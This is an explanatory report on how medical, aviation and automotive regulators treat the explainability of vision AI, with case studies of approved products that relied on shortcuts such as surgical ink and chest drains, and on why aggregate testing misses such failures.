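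A mechanistic explanation could serve that purpose, but the workshop concentrated on other methods. Its case study was OncoFlow, a tool that uses language models and written rules to suggest cancer treatments. Participants discussed plain-language statements of how a product works, step-by-step displays of its reasoning, and numerical methods that score the influence of each input. They doubted whether the numerical methods were reliable, since tools such as SHAP and LIME depend on models that themselves need explaining. The report also lists a finding from earlier MHRA work that explanation methods often add a layer of interpretation without really showing how the system works inside.

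The MHRA's report points makers to BS/AAMI 34971, a technical standard on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices. The standard defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, with the weight of each where possible. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the maker should provide a justification and suitable mitigations. The maker of the collapsed-lung detector could therefore justify its choice of a deep network and control the risk through testing, warnings and a radiologist's review.

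British policy has since turned towards monitoring products in use. The government set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which received 761 responses to its call for evidence. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

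The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a staged route to market, in which hospitals with suitable safeguards would use a product while the maker gathered evidence for full authorisation. The commission also wants fines for makers that break the law and more regular performance reports. It recommends "user-centred design and transparency for device users", but HTN's detailed summary includes no requirement for interpretability evidence.

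The commission reasons that AI products may change quickly and perform differently between hospitals, so a single assessment before sale will miss problems. A regulator could still ask for a mechanistic explanation during the staged period if a product began to fail at some sites. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The next phase of the AI Airlock will focus on monitoring after sale.

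### China and South Korea: opaque algorithms in official rules

In its 2022 review guideline for AI medical devices, China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) distinguishes white-box algorithms, whose features people can relate to medical knowledge, from black-box algorithms, which extract their own features and are hard to relate to that knowledge. For a black-box algorithm, the maker should analyse which factors, such as the scanner, its settings, the mix of diseases and the characteristics of the lesions, affect performance and by how much. The NMPA also recommends relating the algorithm to existing medical knowledge to make it easier to interpret.

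The performance analysis resembles the subgroup testing that the FDA expects, but the NMPA asks for it specifically because the algorithm is opaque. The recommended link to medical knowledge comes closer to explaining how the model works. A maker might offer heatmaps showing that the score depends on the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look. An experiment on the network's internal features would be stronger evidence, but the guideline doesn't require one. NMPA guidelines are also not mandatory, and a maker may use another method that satisfies the underlying regulations.

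South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes a more direct duty to explain. It classes AI used in medical devices as high-impact, and businesses that provide such systems must have a plan for explaining the result and the main criteria behind it, as far as technically feasible. For the collapsed-lung detector, the main criteria seem to include any reliance on drains. The feasibility condition weakens the duty considerably for deep networks, because a maker can argue that current methods explain only part of what the model does.

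| Jurisdiction | Wording on explanation | Legal force | What would probably satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Medical Device Regulation | Mode of action, "scientifically demonstrated if necessary" | Binding now | A description of the software, with test and clinical evidence |
| EU, AI Act | "General logic" of the system; outputs that deployers can interpret | Binding for new devices from 2 August 2028 | Narrow reading: design description and clear instructions. Wide reading: evidence of what the model learned |
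| Britain | Important factors behind a decision, in a form people understand | Technical standard, not law | An explanation, or a justification with mitigations if the system is opaque |
| China | Analysis of factors affecting black-box performance; a recommended link to medical knowledge | Non-mandatory guideline | Tests across those factors, with medical reasoning |
| South Korea | A plan to explain results and their main criteria, where technically feasible | Binding since January 2026 | An account of the main criteria, as far as current methods allow |

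## What do regulators of aircraft and self-driving cars ask of vision systems?

Like medical regulators, aviation and car regulators don't require a mechanistic explanation of a vision system. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, comes closest. It asks the applicant to identify who needs an explanation of the model and why, and to document a method of providing one. Car regulators concentrate on how the whole vehicle behaves.

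### Why neural networks don't fit aviation's usual method

Aviation authorities traditionally rely on traceability to certify software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers link each requirement to the design and code that implement it, and link the code back to the requirements. A reviewer who finds code that isn't linked to a requirement can ask what it is for.

An engineer can write the requirement "locate the runway" for a neural network, but can't trace it to the parameters that fulfil it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation report on machine learning, which described the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". That wording can mislead, because once its parameters are fixed, a trained network normally gives the same output for the same image.

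EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which it defined in a March 2024 concept paper as the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements, perform well on data it has not seen, and remain stable when conditions vary. Engineers traditionally draw the development process as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA extends the V to a W, adding stages for preparing the data, training the model and verifying the result.

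The maker of a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway would first define its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as distance, approach angle, weather and light. The maker would then have to show that its images represent those conditions and that the model performs well in all of them. EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking each one, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). But ten conditions with ten ranges each give ten billion cells, more than anyone could photograph.

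*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set covers every possible input. One alternative is formal verification, which proves that a network's output stays within set limits for a range of inputs. Researchers used the program Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Those networks take only a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and nobody has a mathematical definition of which combinations show a runway. So formal verification can prove that slight changes in brightness don't move the output much, but it can't easily prove that the model has found the runway.

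### What EASA means by explainability

EASA distinguishes between operational and development explainability. Operational explainability is for users such as pilots. A pilot using a traffic-detection system needs timely information about where the other aircraft is and how far to trust the alert. Development explainability is for developers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want a very detailed view of how the system works internally, partly to find bias and to explain why it performs poorly in some conditions.

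Nine objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09, cover explainability for developers, authorities and investigators. The first three are the most relevant here:

- EXP-01: the applicant lists everyone other than the end users who needs an explanation, with their roles and expertise.
- EXP-02: the applicant describes what each group needs. The explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias, and support the absence of unintended behaviour.
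- EXP-03: the applicant documents the methods that meet those needs, at the level of the whole model, of single outputs, or both.

The other six are about how the system operates. It should report its confidence, detect when its inputs or outputs leave the permitted range, and record enough data for someone to explain its behaviour afterwards.

EASA would accept an account of internal features as evidence but wouldn't require it. Its concept paper gives examples of ways to explain the whole model, such as visualising a network's filters and finding the inputs that activate them most, and ways to explain single outputs, such as heatmaps. EASA calls all of its examples illustrative, and none of these examples requires the applicant to alter the network and measure the effect. An applicant could argue that heatmaps and thorough testing meet EASA's stated needs.

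The goals in EXP-02 still give a reviewer a better basis for questions than the FDA's rules do. For example, a landing system might locate runways by the roads beside them. That would be an unintended behaviour, and the applicant has to say how its methods would reveal it. EASA also accepts that an applicant may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. The applicant must then address the remaining risk another way, such as with an independent system that can take over.

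The concept paper isn't binding, although EASA can use it in individual certification projects. In November 2025, the agency began turning its approach into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency lists explainability among the proposal's elements and stresses that operators must understand a system's limitations. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further in the same article and calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses.

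Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with a remote human or none at all.

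The agency's advice to other regulators suggests its priorities. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions to ask applicants about data, validation, human roles and monitoring. None of the questions is about which features a model has learned. The agency recommends a level of explanation that is "fit for the safety and operational context".

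### What internal evidence for a landing system could look like

Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They trained a network to find four key points on a runway, such as its corners, in images taken during the approach. From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

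The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers used K-SVD, an older alternative to a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each description by combining a few patterns from a list of 512. In symbols, *z* ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*₅₁₂*d*₅₁₂, where *z* is the description of a patch, each *d* is a pattern, and nearly all the *x* values are zero. The network's last stage scores a patch with a weighted sum of its 384 numbers, so the researchers could calculate how much weight that stage gives to each pattern.

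They then sorted the patterns into content and style, using images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They counted a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it behaved the same way across all four sources, and otherwise as style, such as haze or colour. The last stage placed almost all its weight on content.

This is useful evidence against shortcuts that differ between image sources, but the test would count a cue common to all four sources as content, and access roads beside runways might be one. The researchers also inspected the weights but did not remove patterns to see whether the predictions changed, so the result is not a mechanistic explanation tested by intervention. They say a full account of a modern network is out of reach and offer their test as a minimum condition.

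The same patterns can be used to monitor the network during flight. A simple classifier used 34 of the 512 patterns to judge whether the network had found enough of a runway for its answer to be relied on. Given one suitable and one unsuitable image from an artificial test set, the classifier ranked them correctly 96% of the time.

The main EASA objectives that Valentin and colleagues cite come from the agency's human-factors guidance, which covers how a system and its crew share an understanding of what is happening. An applicant could probably meet them by displaying the runway's estimated position, without analysing any patterns inside the network. Valentin and colleagues are therefore reading the guidance generously when they say it requires evidence about a model's internal "situation representation".

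### Has any such system been certified?

The leading candidate for certification has been a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that warns pilots of other aircraft. It is called PilotEye on aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista on helicopters. AIN (2025) reported that, according to the company, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were willing to treat the helicopter application as a test case for machine learning. The two agencies had completed two of four audits by June 2025, and AIN (2025) later reported that certification was expected at the end of that year.

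AOPA, the US pilots' association, says PilotEye is undergoing certification by both agencies at the same time. Neither product appears to have received approval. EASA's September 2026 conference paper describes the industry as exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

Daedalean was seeking certification at level C on aviation's scale of software assurance, where level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA has said it will initially refuse machine learning of this kind at levels A and B because some of the evidence it would want doesn't yet exist. A traffic detector that supplements the pilot's own eyes can qualify for level C or below, but a system that lands the aircraft with no independent check would probably need level A or B.

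### Safety cases for automated driving

Developers of self-driving cars usually organise their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a broad claim, for example that a vehicle can carry passengers in one city by day and night. The developer divides this into narrower claims, such as "the vehicle detects pedestrians early enough to stop", and supports each with evidence. That evidence may include track tests, simulations, miles on public roads and plans to monitor the vehicles in service. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover.

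A safety case can include interpretability evidence but doesn't have to. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a network recognises pedestrians partly by the crossings they walk on. The developer could test the network on people crossing the road elsewhere, or reduce the activity of features that respond to crossings and measure how many pedestrians the network then misses. Either could provide evidence for the safety case, but the first would usually be easier to explain to a regulator.

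UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways without the driver's constant attention. These cars need approval before sale, and the authority tests the vehicle and audits the maker's safety documentation. The maker must list the inputs the system senses and describe how they affect its behaviour, but this doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. The maker can say that the car brakes for a slower car ahead without explaining how the network recognises a car.

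EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, takes a similar approach, with audits, tests and reports from vehicles in use. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a broader draft regulation, built around a safety case and an audit of the maker's safety management, and sent it to a vote in June. None of these texts expressly requires an explanation of how the perception network works. The AI Act adds little for now, because its high-risk duties apply to cars only through later vehicle rules.

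In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so there is no step like FDA clearance at which a federal reviewer could ask for an explanation. Federal standards include tests of some vision functions, such as whether automatic brakes stop the car for a pedestrian dummy in daylight and darkness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also collects crash reports from automated vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. It can demand technical information during an investigation, which may be the most realistic point for US regulators to obtain evidence about how a vision system works internally.

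### What investigators asked for after the Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vehicle had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The perception software, working mostly from radar and laser scans, classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she was walking into the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

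The investigators could reconstruct all this from the vehicle's logs and from rules that engineers had written. They didn't need to know which learned features made the classification waver, and their published findings don't explain why it did. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require safety assessments from developers and evaluate them, and that Uber complete a safety management system, but it didn't recommend mechanistic explanations.

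An explanation of the classifier might have shown why it misclassified a person with a bicycle. But the fatal design error was discarding the history whenever the label changed, which an ordinary code review or a test with an unstable label could have revealed. EASA's recording objective, EXP-09, would have helped these investigators more than an analysis of the network's features.

### Where the differences come from

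The hazard of flight best explains why EASA limits how safety-critical a system's role can be and insists on monitoring during flight. A radiologist can look at an X-ray again, while a crew close to the ground may have seconds to notice an error that endangers everyone aboard. The hazard doesn't explain EASA's interest in explainability, because self-driving cars can also kill within seconds and their regulators ask for much less information about the model.

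That interest comes more from aviation's tradition of tracing requirements to code. Reviewers who expect a reason for every piece of software will ask what a network has learned that nobody specified. Car and medical regulators have relied more on tests of the finished product, so a network that passes those tests requires less change to their usual method.

The number of test cases also matters. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures on large aircraft is one in a billion flight hours, so demonstrating it by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. The world's roughly forty million commercial flights a year, at two hours each, would take almost 40 years to add up to that many hours. Software at level C has a much less demanding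 target, which is one reason to start there.

US driving causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the same calculation a self-driving system would have to cover 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A large robotaxi fleet can cover that distance, but only after someone has allowed it onto the road, and a major software update makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. Medical vision systems make errors often enough to measure before sale. A detector that misses 5% of collapsed lungs should miss about ten in a test set with 200 of them, so a regulator can learn a good deal from a modest study if its patients resemble those the product will be used on.

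## Which systems passed review and then proved to rely on the wrong cues?

The clearest case is a skin-cancer classifier sold in Europe that treated surgical ink as a sign of melanoma. A chest X-ray product that the FDA cleared in 2022 may respond similarly to chest drains, though the evidence is weaker. Other marketed products have performed badly for reasons that are unrelated to shortcuts or unknown. Most famous examples of shortcuts come from research models that no regulator reviewed.

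### The skin-cancer classifier and the surgical ink

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a purple ink, before cutting it out. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how the ink affected Moleanalyzer-Pro, a neural network from the German company FotoFinder that had European approval as a medical device. The network had learned from more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths, each with a diagnosis.

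The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink on the skin. The lesions were the same in both sets, so a large difference in the scores almost had to come from the ink. Without ink, the classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 moles, a specificity of 84.1%. With ink, it wrongly flagged 58, a specificity of 45.8%. The number of false positives more than tripled, and their rate rose by 38 percentage points, which people often misdescribe as a rise of about 40%.

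The ink also raised the scores of melanomas. The classifier detected 22 of the 23 melanomas when they were unmarked and all 23 when they were marked with ink, so the likely harm was unnecessary surgery rather than missed cancer.

Winkler and colleagues then cropped the ink out of the pictures, and specificity rose to 97.2%, with only three false alarms. This was higher than on the unmarked photographs, so the surrounding skin or the size of the mole in the frame may also have influenced the scores. Heatmaps also highlighted the ink, but the paired photographs are stronger evidence because they tested cause and effect directly. The researchers suggested, but did not confirm, that ink was more common in the melanoma photographs used for training, which would make it a typical confounder.

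Ink lowered the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, only from 0.969 to 0.922. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so the classifier still ranked most pairs correctly, but many more moles crossed the fixed threshold for an alarm.

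The same group found a larger effect with scale bars, the small rulers that some skin cameras print on the image. Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added six bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Specificity was 87.9% without a bar. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, so in the worst case the classifier called every benign mole a melanoma. The other two made no significant difference, so a clinic's results could depend on which company made its camera.

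Both studies recommended keeping the marks out of the pictures. FotoFinder does not appear to have announced a product change in response to either. The classifier in the scale-bar study was trained on more than 150,000 images, more than in the first study, but it is unknown whether the extra images reduced the effect of ink.

### A chest X-ray detector and the chest drain

Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage Pneumothorax, from the Australian company Annalise.ai, is a real product that closely resembles the collapsed-lung detector used as an example in earlier sections. It moves X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, up the radiologist's queue. The FDA gave it 510(k) clearance in February 2022. According to the FDA's summary, reprinted by the consultancy Innolitics, the software had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 92.2% on 949 X-rays from four US hospital sites.

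*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax*, a preprint by Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues from that July, tested the software on 985 X-rays from four hospitals in one US network and found almost the same overall accuracy. Specialist radiologists also checked each image for ten other findings, including chest drains. Among X-rays that showed a drain but no collapsed lung, the software raised a false alarm more than half the time. It did equally badly when there was air under the skin or in the centre of the chest, both of which often accompany a collapsed lung. Annalise.ai funded the study and employed three of its authors, which makes the unfavourable result more believable.

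Hillis and colleagues suggested that the software might be using drains and the other findings as cues, or that it might be reacting to traces of a collapsed lung that had already healed. They proposed checking where the software located the problem by using another version that outlines the suspected area. The cleared version cannot include this feature because it is triage software.

A third possible explanation is that some of the false alarms were correct. The researchers had selected 500 X-rays whose original reports described a collapsed lung and 500 whose reports did not. Their own radiologists, who saw only the X-rays, found no collapsed lung in 550. The original reports must have described one in at least 50 of those. The software raised only about 44 false alarms, so these disputed cases could account for many of them, particularly in patients with drains, who may still have had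 a little air around the lung. Testing the software on X-rays of patients who had a drain only to remove fluid would help to separate the explanations. If it flagged those too, it would probably be relying on the drain.

Missing a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain would be the more dangerous failure. Hillis and colleagues reported no such weakness. In an earlier study, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) looked specifically for it in a related product, Annalise CXR, which checks for 124 findings. On 2,557 sets of chest X-rays, the product's AUC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain.

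The two studies are compatible, because a detector can recognise untreated collapsed lungs and still raise false alarms whenever an image shows a drain. Seah and colleagues included 280 patients with drains in their test set but did not report results for them separately. They also measured only AUC, which had hidden most of the effect of ink on the skin classifier. Most of the authors worked for the company, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

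Seah and colleagues attributed the good result to the training labels. Radiologists had labelled drains as a separate finding, so training encouraged the network to distinguish them from collapsed lungs. Of the study's four subgroups, only patients who were not upright had no training label of their own, and their AUC fell the most, to 0.968. This is weak support for the explanation, because a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

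### What the FDA's public summaries report about drains

None of the five public summaries below appears to give separate results for patients with and without drains, although the confidential files may. Such results would be a good sign that the FDA's rule on testing for confounders works.

| Product | X-rays in the pneumothorax test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Subgroups with published findings |
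|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR-PTX-PE | 613 | 94.5% | 96.4% | Sex, age |
| BraveCX | 3,245 | 93.4% | 97.3% | View, sex, age, body mass index, ethnicity |
| Critical Care Suite | 804 | 84.3% | 93.2% | Size of the collapse |
| SmartChest | 300 | 92.7% | 97.3% | None |
| Annalise Enterprise, 2025 version | Not given separately | 95.0% | 94.1% | None |

The FDA summary for qXR-PTX-PE lists "presence of hardware" among the confounders in the test data. Hardware probably includes drains, along with pacemakers and other devices, so the maker had at least considered the problem. FDA's *510(k) Summary* for SmartChest describes the mix of hospitals, scanners and patients but gives only overall accuracy.

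BraveCX raises the most doubt. According to the summary on Innolitics, its maker tested it on three public image collections, including one from the US National Institutes of Health. Seah and colleagues describe that collection as having a strong correlation between collapsed lungs and drains. Three radiologists relabelled the test images for BraveCX, but the drains are still visible in them. There is no evidence that BraveCX relies on drains, but its published results can't rule that out, because a model that did could also score well on such images.

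GE's Critical Care Suite offers some reassurance of a different kind because it marks the suspected location of the collapsed lung. In the summary reprinted by Innolitics, the marked area at least partly matched the correct region of the lung in 98.1% of the cases the software had correctly flagged. The software found 96.3% of large collapses but only 75.0% of small ones. Before an earlier version reached the market, GE also found that the algorithm had mistaken the gap between a patient's arm and body for a collapsed lung. GE says better image annotation fixed this.

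The FDA (2025) summary for a later Annalise product shows that review can produce a useful warning about a confounder. The product detects five conditions, and its indications for use state that specificity for fluid around the lung may fall in patients with scarring or a thickened lung lining. There is no similar warning about drains and collapsed lungs, although the preprint had reported that problem almost three years earlier. The table gives the accuracy at one of the five thresholds in the summary.

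### Marketed products that failed for other reasons

Poor results alone don't show that a product uses a shortcut. Moleanalyzer-Pro did badly again in two Australian clinics, according to *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025). It missed 42 of 114 melanomas, including 8 of the 29 invasive ones, and wrongly flagged 120 of 259 other lesions. But doctors had already judged every lesion suspicious enough to biopsy, so the study lacked the obviously harmless moles that raise a classifier's score. Miller and colleagues did not establish whether ink, camera settings or anything else in the pictures contributed to the errors.

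A high share of false alarms can also occur because a condition is rare. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested AI-Rad Companion, another marketed chest X-ray product, on patients of whom only 2% had a collapsed lung. At its most sensitive setting, the software detected 70% of these cases, with a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 such patients, it would correctly flag 14 of the 20 with a collapsed lung and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. More than three-quarters of its alerts would be false even if it had learned the right features. The low sensitivity is a more serious concern, but the study had few positive cases, and the radiologists' reports also identified only 70%.

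Some products have trouble with cases that are hard for people too. *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools* (2023) compared four products with radiology reports. The study covered 2,040 consecutive patients at four Danish hospitals, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society whose journal published it. The products gave more false positives than the reports did, and their performance fell when the abnormality was small or the X-ray showed several findings. A shortcut could explain some of the errors on X-rays with several findings, but so could the difficulty of reading them.

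Products with the same legal status can perform very differently. In a British comparison of CE-marked products for detecting collapsed lungs, sensitivity ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*. The makers could supply different threshold scores, so part of this range may reflect the thresholds they chose.

Error rates can also differ between groups of patients. In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Nguyen and colleagues ran a commercial mammography product on 4,855 screening exams of women without cancer. Compared with white women, Black women had about 1.5 times the odds of a false positive, and Asian women had lower odds. The software might have learned a cue linked to race, or the groups might have differed in breast density, in harmless abnormalities or in how well the training data represented them. The study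 was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

In other cases the problem is how people use a product. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to healthcare providers about software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain after a stroke. It warned that some users might not understand that the software only prioritises scans and may not check every artery. A doctor who takes the lack of an alert to mean that no artery is blocked could miss a stroke even if the software works as designed. Clearer labels and training would help, but a mechanistic explanation would not.

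### What recalls and incident reports reveal

Recalls are the most systematic record of what goes wrong after clearance. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common category was diagnostic or measurement error.

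That category groups faults by their result, so it would include a wrong measurement whether it came from a coding error, a damaged sensor, a wrong unit or a learned shortcut. Some of the devices also don't analyse images. The recall figures are therefore good evidence that authorised AI devices often need correction, but we can't tell from them how often shortcuts are the cause.

Incident reports have the same weakness. In February 2026, Reuters described reports to the FDA of malfunctions and patient injuries involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, after its maker added AI. The company then responsible for the system disputed any link between the AI and the injuries. Such reports can show that something went wrong during an operation, but to attribute it to the software, an investigator would need to know what the system displayed, whether that was wrong, and whether the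 surgeon acted on it.

### The famous examples come from research models

*"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) reviews the best-known cases in medical imaging. They include a pneumonia model that used the markers on portable X-rays from intensive care, and collapsed-lung models that relied on chest drains. Researchers built these models, and the ones that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, to study the technology. None of them passed a regulator's review, so they are not evidence that a regulator failed.

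Ordinary training easily produces shortcuts. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes tests on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 760 of whom had a collapsed lung. Established models trained only on public data reached an AUC of just 0.778, and in some subgroups they did no better than guessing because of their bias towards chest tubes. In a second benchmark, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, the research model CheXNet did poorly at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube and improved as the share of patients with tubes rose.

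The first of these studies also reduced the problem by training a new model on fewer images, but with marks showing where the lung's lining had come away from the chest wall. The new model's AUC was 0.877, and it was much less biased towards tubes. Companies can pay for this kind of labelling, as Annalise.ai and GE did, so results from research models may exaggerate the risk in commercial products. But a maker that relies on public data and simple labels could easily reproduce the same fault.

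### Why so few marketed cases are known

Few outsiders can test these products properly. Hillis and colleagues had the software at their hospitals, funding from its maker, and up to three specialist radiologists for each X-ray. The skin study needed 130 lesions with known diagnoses and matched photographs of each. Researchers without a company's cooperation may have to buy the product, and its licence may not allow them to publish a comparison. Images are also hard to get because hospitals can't freely share patients' scans.

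Hospitals that already use a product are in a better position, but they see its errors one at a time. If the software misses a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, a radiologist reading the X-ray later will probably find it and may not think the miss worth reporting. Even if the hospital reports it, a single miss looks the same whether the software relies on drains or made an ordinary mistake. The pattern appears only when someone sorts many results by whether the patient had a drain, which requires a record of drains and a reliable diagnosis for every X-ray.

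## Why did performance testing miss the shortcuts?

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling the images they've collected and putting some aside before training. The test catches a network that has only memorised its training images, because it will do badly on the others, but it doesn't catch one that relies on a shortcut. If most images of collapsed lungs in a hospital's records also show a chest drain, most of those in the test set will too, so detecting drains will raise the network's score in the test as much as it did in training.

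### Why the score rises with the shortcut

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 X-rays showing a collapsed lung, 800 also show a drain. The software relies partly on the drain.

| Invented example | Cases | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 784 | 16 | 98% |
| Without a drain | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 884 | 116 | 88.4% |

The software misses half of the collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who have no drain, even though its overall sensitivity is a respectable 88.4%. That figure also depends heavily on the mix of cases. The same software would score 95.6% if 95% of the cases had a drain and 74% if half did. A maker that chose between models by overall sensitivity could pick the wrong one. A second network that ignored drains and found 85% of collapsed lungs in both groups would be much safer for untreated patients, but its overall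 sensitivity would be 3.4 points lower.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a research model similar to the one in this invented case. The network was trained on the public chest X-ray collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The researchers warned that a regulator could approve such a model based on its overall result. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models combining images with text have a related weakness, failing badly on particular findings.

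Representative data don't solve the problem, because a representative sample of hospital X-rays also contains the drains. For example, the FDA summary for SmartChest, one of the cleared products that detect collapsed lungs, describes training images from an unfiltered stream of examinations at four French institutions and calls their distribution "necessarily representative" of real life.

### Too few of the patients who matter

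The obvious remedy is to report results separately for patients without drains. With 200 such cases and a measured sensitivity of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. With 20 cases, it is about plus or minus 22 points, or 28% to 72%. That whole range is far below 98%, so 20 cases are enough to reveal a failure this large, but not a moderate one. If the software found 17 of the 20, the interval would run from about 64% to 95%, and a reviewer couldn't tell whether the weakness was serious or trivial.

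Larger samples are hard to collect. If 2% of a hospital's chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, and a fifth of those patients have no drain, finding 200 suitable cases would mean reviewing 50,000 consecutive X-rays. Makers can search radiologists' reports for positive cases instead, but they still need someone to check each image for a drain.

Even measuring performance separately for male and female patients requires a large study. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a study of tuberculosis software would need about 139 patients of each sex with the disease to measure a sensitivity near 90% with reasonable precision for each sex. If 10% of those tested have tuberculosis, the study would need nearly 2,800 people. Of the 21 datasets the researchers checked, 14 may have been too small.

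When a maker publishes only an overall figure, readers can still work out how bad the result for a subgroup could be. Walston and colleagues give the formula:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ subgroup's share of the cases

The subgroup's sensitivity is lowest if every missed case belongs to it. In the invented example, overall sensitivity is 88.4% and the subgroup makes up 20% of positive cases, so the minimum is 42%, not far below the true 50%.

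The FDA summary for qXR-PTX-PE, another of the cleared products, reports that the software found 190 of 201 collapsed lungs. It doesn't give the number of patients without a chest drain. If there were 40 and they accounted for all 11 misses, sensitivity for those patients would be about 73%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures can't exclude it. The lowest AUC in the summary's breakdown by sex, 0.925, is for the 37 patients whose sex wasn't recorded. Its confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 1.00, so the low value could reflect a real weakness or chance.

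### Subgroups that nobody recorded

US rules require results for relevant confounders, but a maker can separate test images with chest drains from those without only if someone has labeled them. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, has no drain labels. To build a test set balanced between patients with and without drains, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) obtained drain labels for some of the images, trained a second network to find drains in the others, and discarded every image on which that network was unsure. The second network had an AUC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, so some of its labels are probably wrong.

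Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subgroups that can affect a model's results. In one of the three methods they tried for finding these subgroups, experts list the important ones in advance and label the test images accordingly. This showed that a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% found only 90.0% of subtle fractures. But experts can't list a subgroup they haven't thought of, and a new treatment can make their list out of date.

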